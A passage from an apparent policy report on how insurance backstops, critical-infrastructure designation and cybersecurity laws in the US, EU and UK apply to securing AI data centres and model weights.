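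The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on 28 September. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, reports that the two bills differ, so the chambers still have to agree on one text. No agreement had been reported by early December. The Indian Express' *US Congress lame-duck session explained* (2026) notes that unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027.

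A lapse in January would leave almost a year to renew the programme, but insurers are already negotiating policies that run past that date. The date also matters to lenders who require terrorism cover for new buildings. Neither bill appears to change the three tests that make cyberattacks hard to certify.

### Britain's terrorism pool

Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings in London led insurers to withdraw terrorism cover. Insurers pay premiums into a common fund before any attack, whereas the American scheme collects money afterwards. The British Treasury lends Pool Re money if the fund runs out.

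Since 2018 Pool Re has covered physical damage that terrorists cause by hacking, and the income lost as a result. If terrorists hacked a cooling system and the chips burned out, the scheme could pay. It would not pay if the chips shut down undamaged or if someone copied the weights. The American programme is broader in principle because it covers many cyber policies as well as property policies.

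Both countries still have to decide who counts as a terrorist. Officials and insurers from such schemes met in March 2026 and discussed how hard it is to identify attackers and to deal with attacks that cross borders, according to the Federal Insurance Office.

### The case for a separate cyber backstop

In its June 2026 report, the Federal Insurance Office says some cyberattacks could cause catastrophic losses that most cyber policies don't cover, and calls this a potential "protection gap". The report doesn't estimate the gap's size or recommend a new programme. In 2022, GAO asked the office and CISA to assess whether the risk justified a federal response, and Naamane reported in September 2025 that the request was still open.

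The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to act. FDD argues in a comment to the Treasury, *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), that neither insurers nor reinsurers can solve the accumulation problem on their own, and that AI tools for finding software flaws are making it worse.

FDD's design copies parts of the terrorism programme. Each insurer would pay a fixed amount first and then a small share of further claims. The government would pay the rest up to a cap and recover its money through surcharges. Unlike in the terrorism programme, the government would pay once cyber losses across the industry passed a threshold, with no certification required. This would avoid all three obstacles GAO identified, because nobody would have to establish what the attackers wanted.

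The programme would cover only risks that insurers already accept, so it would exclude war. FDD argues that a government that wants to protect companies against cyber war should sell them insurance directly or give them aid after an attack. It also wants insurers to keep their war exclusions narrow, so that peacetime attacks by states stay insured.

The benefits for an AI data centre would be limited. Stolen weights would remain uninsured. The insured losses from an attack that shut down a single campus would probably fall far below any industry-wide threshold, since even the large Aon package described earlier offers only $400 million of cyber cover. Customers of a cloud company that went down, and their insurers, would benefit most. AI developers would gain indirectly if cheaper reinsurance led insurers to sell more cover for cyberattacks.

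Other groups think a new programme is premature. In comments to the Treasury, the NAIC said cyber cover is not nearly as scarce as terrorism cover was after 2001, and an insurers' trade association said private solutions were still developing. Falling cyber premiums are evidence that private insurers can cover ordinary claims, but weaker evidence that they can cover catastrophes, which are easy to underprice.

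### Moral hazard and security conditions

Naamane warns that a backstop with no security requirements could lead some companies to rely on federal help instead of protecting themselves, which economists call moral hazard. In the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, a company facing a $5 billion loss did best by spending $9 million a year on security, which left a 0.2% chance of a breach.

If a backstop let the company buy $4 billion of cover at a price that didn't depend on its defences, the company would bear only $1 billion of the loss. Its optimal security spending would fall to about $3.5 million, and its chance of a breach would rise to about 0.45%. The total expected loss would more than double, from $10 million to $22 million a year, before counting any harm to national security.

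Surcharges do not encourage better security, because careful and careless companies pay them alike. A fee charged in advance could in theory vary with a company's defences. FDD thinks such fees would be hard to set at first because data is scarce, so it prefers surcharges in the early years.

Naamane suggests tying federal help for cyber losses to security requirements. In the example, requiring the company to keep its $9 million defences would bring the chance of a breach back to 0.2%. FDD proposes a weaker condition, that insurers share anonymised data about incidents and their clients' defences. This would help everyone learn which measures work, but wouldn't force any company to adopt them.

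Security conditions work only if someone checks that clients meet them. FDD reports that insurers still rely mainly on what clients say about their own security and have not used the claims process to enforce those promises. A government would find it even harder to enforce them through claims, because refusing to pay after a disaster could bankrupt thousands of companies at once. Inspectors would therefore need to check the defences before the government sold the cover. They could test a hard-wired trip on a cooling system on site, but nobody has a reliable test of whether a company could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

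## What critical-infrastructure regulation demands and what failure costs

Governments can also require security without offering operators anything in return. They do this mostly through laws on critical infrastructure, meaning systems they have formally designated as essential. These laws put a price on the risk of a rare attack through the certain yearly cost of the required measures and the expected fine for skipping them, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught.

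### The price of a missing safeguard

The European Union's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, covers "essential entities", which include large cloud and data centre companies. Each EU country must set a maximum fine for them of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose a cloud company with a turnover of €30 billion could comply for €12 million a year (both figures are invented):

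1. The maximum fine is 2% of €30 billion, or €600 million.
2. If the company skips the measures and has a 5% chance a year of receiving the full fine, the expected cost is €30 million, so complying is cheaper.
3. If the regulator would impose only a tenth of the maximum, the expected cost is €3 million. A company that thought only about money would break the rules.

If regulators impose the full fine, compliance pays for itself once the chance of a finding exceeds 2% a year. If they impose a tenth of it, the chance has to exceed 20%. The maximum fine therefore matters less than how often inspectors visit and how strict they are. A GPU cloud with a turnover of €200 million faces a maximum fine of €10 million, so a 5% annual chance of that fine has an expected cost of €500,000 a year. Managers may have more reason to worry than the company, because NIS2 lets authorities seek a temporary ban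 on a chief executive whose company ignores their orders.

Regulators fine companies for missing safeguards, so a company that took appropriate measures and reported on time owes nothing, even if a foreign intelligence service broke in. A company with poor defences can owe millions without having been attacked. An attack does make a finding of non-compliance more likely, because it prompts an investigation.

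Fining companies for missing safeguards is a sensible way to deal with rare attacks. Suppose regulators instead charged $600 million after every breach, whatever the defences. In the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, the company's loss from a breach would rise from $5 billion to $5.6 billion, but its best level of security spending would rise only from $9 million to about $9.6 million. A fine based on inspections can have a much larger effect, but only for safeguards that an inspector can check.

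### Whether American data centres are critical infrastructure

Sources disagree on whether the US has designated data centres as critical infrastructure. The think tank New America writes that National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which President Biden signed in April 2024, designated them as a critical part of US infrastructure. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), they have no designation under NSM-22 and fall under several sectors with different lead agencies.

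NSM-22 supports the American Security Project. In it, the White House reaffirmed the 16 existing critical-infrastructure sectors and a lead agency for each. The list, which the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) sets out, includes information technology, communications and energy, but neither data centres nor AI. New America is right only in the loose sense that many data centres belong to companies in one of the 16 sectors, most obviously information technology.

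In August 2026 the White House removed data centres from its list of critical and emerging technologies, the Russian news site CNews reported. Agencies consult that list when they set export controls, screen foreign investment and fund research, but it does not determine which sectors count as critical infrastructure.

A new critical-infrastructure sector would get a lead agency and government help, but binding rules might need a new law. The American Security Project says lead agencies have authority to set minimum security requirements, but the law firm Freshfields points out that agencies can create mandatory requirements only under powers they already have.

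Some federal rules apply to data centres. WilmerHale lists reviews of foreign investment, a Justice Department programme that restricts countries of concern from accessing sensitive data, and export controls on advanced chips. The American Security Project says that commercial clouds hosting federal systems must meet physical security rules meant to deter insiders. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre.

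### The call for an AI sector

In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector led by CISA. The proposed sector, described in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026), would cover models, their weights, data centres, chips and the platforms that serve models to customers. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal, argue that so many services depend on so few models that one attack could spread across several sectors. They chose CISA because it already leads eight sectors and coordinates work across agencies.

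Designation would give companies federal help, often free, such as incident response, security software and threat intelligence. This would probably benefit smaller GPU clouds most, since hyperscalers already employ their own threat analysts.

Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that making AI a critical-infrastructure sector would face two obstacles. The space and cloud industries have also asked for sector status, and naming a lead agency for AI would start a dispute over authority, because the Commerce and Treasury departments already play large parts in AI policy. Hayden still expects the government to cover the most capable models eventually, possibly through an existing sector.

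CISA's capacity is another problem. The agency lost about a third of its staff during the first year of the Trump administration, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). In September it had about 250 recruits waiting for security clearances, and the homeland security secretary had promised to refill about 600 jobs. The administration also eliminated the framework for critical infrastructure security in 2025 and did not propose a replacement until July 2026, according to *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026).

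Adding the largest AI companies to CISA's list of "Systemically Important Entities" would be a narrower step that might achieve much of the same, and it would not require anyone to settle the boundaries of an AI sector. According to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, the agency identifies these entities and also advises the president on sector designations.

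### The American reporting rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. The rule CISA proposed in 2024 to implement it would require companies to report substantial incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing they had happened, and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still going on in mid-November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review expects the rule to take effect early in 2027. Until then, most AI companies have no federal duty to report attacks.

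CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). These are generally companies that operate in one of the 16 sectors and are too large to count as small businesses. Oracle would almost certainly qualify. An AI developer probably would too, as a provider of information technology, but Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* warns that unclear sector boundaries leave many companies unsure whether they are covered. IAPS wants the government to ensure the rule covers AI data centres.

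The theft of model weights would probably count as a substantial incident, because the proposal's definition includes a substantial loss of confidentiality. However, the 72-hour reporting period starts only when the victim suspects an incident, and a skilled spy may go undetected for years.

The act sets no fixed fine for failing to report. CISA can ask for information, issue a subpoena and have the Justice Department take the company to court. The expected penalty for not reporting is therefore low, at least for a company that thinks nobody will find out. Companies that do report get some legal protection, because courts cannot admit the reports as evidence. This partly removes the fear that naming a state as the attacker will help an insurer refuse a claim, though the insurer can still look for the underlying evidence.

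### The European rules

NIS2 requires security measures proportionate to the risk, including access controls, backups, encryption and checks on suppliers. These must cover the physical environment as well as the computers, so leaving a cooling controller unprotected could break the law. According to Mondaq, the landlord of a data centre and the cloud company inside may each have these duties.

A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Under detailed rules from 2024, a data centre provider must report if its service is limited for more than an hour or if someone compromises physical access. Cloud and data centre companies must also report incidents that could expose their own trade secrets, so a cloud company whose own model weights were stolen would have to tell the authorities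 even if its service kept running.

NIS2 does not treat a company's in-house data centre as a data centre service. An AI developer that builds a site only for its own training might therefore not be subject to its data centre rules, though it could fall under NIS2 for another service it sells.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets EU supervisors oversee technology suppliers on which many banks and insurers depend. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the data centre landlords Equinix and Digital Realty. Supervisors can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. A supplier that blocks an inspection or withholds information can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily turnover, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, that is up to about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over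 six months.

Supervisors can use the daily payment to make a supplier cooperate, but not to make it follow their recommendations. If the supplier refuses to follow them, supervisors can ultimately make financial firms stop using its service. Supervisors have also published a first annual overview of major incidents under DORA, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). But DORA concerns services to finance, so a site that only trains AI models is outside its main purpose.

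The EU's AI Act is the only one of the three European laws that directly protects models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty applies to developers that sell in the EU, wherever the machines are. On a plain reading, OpenAI would be accountable to the EU for the security of cooling equipment in Texas that another company owns.

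Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. The law doesn't define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice asks developers to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It is unclear whether the duty covers models that a company uses only internally, the kind the SL5 draft is meant to protect.

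### Britain

Britain, unlike the United States, has designated data centres as critical national infrastructure. It did so in September 2024, according to the House of Commons Library's *Data centres* (2026). The designation brought government support but no new legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose such duties, but it has not yet become law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to take the Bill up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

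The Bill would cover data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee them and that the definition includes power and cooling. The Bill would therefore cover a developer's own training site, which NIS2 does not, and an Abilene-sized campus would be more than 80 times the higher threshold.

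Operators would have to report an incident within 24 hours and again within 72 hours, as in the EU, and then tell customers who were likely to have suffered harm. They would have to report a serious intrusion even if it had not interrupted anything, which matters because state hackers can spend years preparing an attack. The Bill's first version, from 2025, set a maximum fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

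The government has since also proposed powers over suppliers. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, reports that these could include a ban on buying from risky vendors. Lord Holmes, a member of the upper house, said ministers could make companies submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for clearance before signing, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. Requiring clearance could catch a compromised controller that a penetration test would miss, but it could also delay construction.

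Britain has a separate regime similar to DORA. Since January 2025, the Treasury has been able to designate critical suppliers to the financial sector. The Bank of England and the financial regulators then oversee these suppliers, and the strongest sanctions they can impose are public criticism and limits on serving financial firms, rather than fines. Those sanctions would matter to a hyperscaler with many British banks as customers, but not to a GPU cloud that rents only to AI developers.

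### What California and New York ask about weights

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a company could comply by publishing a framework that aims for RAND's SL2 and following it.

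Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so this rule would not require a developer to report that a foreign intelligence service had quietly copied its model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a 10% chance of being found in violation has an expected cost of at most $100,000.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to publish frameworks, but gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

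These laws may work better through reputation than through fines. Customers, insurers and journalists can check a company's conduct against its published framework, and a company that breaks it may have to explain itself to all of them. But companies may respond by promising less. Anthropic's current standard already excludes insiders who work for a state, so failing to stop one would not break it.

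### Why electricity companies can pass on the cost

The US electricity sector has a mandatory national standard for security, which data centres lack. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation, and in 2019 one company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations. According to the American Security Project, NERC's 2026 assessment rated insiders as the most serious threat, but nobody produces an equivalent rating for AI data centres in the same regions.

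Customers pay most of the cost. Utilities with regulated prices can usually recover security spending that regulators consider prudent, and Congress told FERC to allow this for the cost of meeting mandatory standards on the high-voltage network. If a utility spends $30 million on security equipment that lasts ten years, and its regulator allows an 8% return, it recovers $3 million of the cost in the first year and earns a return of $2.4 million. With a million customers, that comes to $5.40 each.

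An AI data centre has no regulator to set its price and no captive customers. If it spends more than its competitors, they can undercut it. A long lease makes the problem worse, because the landlord may be unable to raise the rent when the rules change.

A utility with regulated prices earns a return on equipment, so it can profit from buying more than it needs. A commission that wants to keep bills low may also refuse sensible spending. Regulators can require security without guaranteeing that companies recover its cost. Power producers that sell at market prices have to meet the same standards as regulated utilities, and they generally have to earn the money back in the market.

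Data centres could do the same if a rule applied to all of them. In the earlier illustration, SL5 construction added $310 million a year to the cost of a site like Abilene, or about 3.5 cents an hour for each of its million H100 equivalents. If such a chip rents for $2 an hour (an assumed price), customers would pay less than 2% more. Slower research would add to the cost, and competitors in countries without the rule could still charge less. But for the building itself, the main obstacle seems to be that no company wants to pay before its competitors do.

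### Which rules expect a hostile state

None of the binding rules requires an operator to withstand RAND's OC4 or OC5 attackers.

| Rule | Who must comply | Highest penalty | Level of attacker it names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIS2 | Cloud and data centre companies | €10 million or 2% of turnover, or more if a country chooses | None |
| DORA | Critical suppliers to finance | 1% of daily turnover, for up to six months | None |
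| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models | €15 million or 3% of turnover | None |
| British Bill (not yet law) | Data centres above 1 or 10 megawatts | £17 million or 4% of turnover in the first version | None |
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | $1 million per violation | The developer chooses |
| US electricity standards | Owners and operators of the main grid | More than $1 million per violation per day | None |

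There are good reasons for this. The same rules cover small colocation companies and hyperscalers, and hardly any small company could hold off an intelligence service. A regulator would also struggle to prove that a company met such a standard, since outside experts disagree about whether any company can meet it.

The rules that name foreign states, including American investment reviews and British proposals on vendors, mostly control who may own, supply or use a site. They would keep a hostile government from buying access to a site, but not from hacking it.

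CISA's CI Fortify, launched in May 2026, comes closest to a defence against state sabotage. Collins (2026) reports in *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that CISA tells operators to prepare to disconnect their operational technology from suppliers and business networks, run it in isolation and restore compromised systems. This is good advice for a cooling plant whose control systems an enemy may already have entered, but it is voluntary, so operators face no penalty for ignoring it.

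Most proposals seem modest, judging by the sums involved. The American Security Project wants at least $2 billion of extra spending on cyber and physical defences for AI data centres by 2030, only slightly more than the $1.6 billion assumed for SL5 at a single site in the earlier illustration.

### When compliance crowds out security

Security staff often complain that rules divert effort from the most important work. The strongest version of this argument is that a rule can leave a company less safe than before.

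In the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, a company did best by spending $9 million a year, which left a 0.2% chance of a breach. Suppose a new rule makes it spend $4 million on audits and paperwork that do nothing to stop a state attacker. If its budget stays at $9 million, $5 million remains for useful defences. The chance of a breach rises to 0.33%, and the expected loss from $10 million to about $17 million a year.

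If the budget isn't fixed, the company should still buy $9 million of useful defences, which are worth as much as before, and treat the $4 million as an extra cost. The rule then wastes money but doesn't weaken security. Crowding out therefore depends on a real shortage. In this field, that is most likely a shortage of skilled people, because a company can borrow money for an audit but can't quickly hire another engineer who understands accelerator firmware.

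Overlapping rules make the shortage worse just after an attack. In the first three days, a large cloud company could owe reports to several governments, each with its own form and definition of an incident, and the people who know what happened are also the ones trying to remove the intruder. CISA received many comments asking for lighter and better coordinated reporting, according to MeriTalk, and Microsoft asked British lawmakers not to regulate the same data centres twice. For most companies, though, the burden should be small. In 2024 CISA estimated that its reporting rule would cost industry about $1.4 billion over 11 years, or roughly $4,400 for each organisation covered.

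Compliance can also create a false sense of security. The retailer Target passed an audit of its payment-card security in September 2013, and within about three months hackers had stolen the details of 40 million cards. After a clean audit, a board may turn down its security chief's next request, and an attacker can read the published standard to learn what most companies will have checked.

The argument is weakest for companies that had done little. A rule that forces a careless landlord to separate its cooling controls from its office network removes an easy route for all attackers, including states. Regulators can also reduce crowding out by requiring results that they can test. For example, an inspector can stop the coolant flow to a rack and see whether the power cuts out. This takes less of an engineer's time than documenting the controller's password policy and reveals more about whether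 the site would survive an attack.
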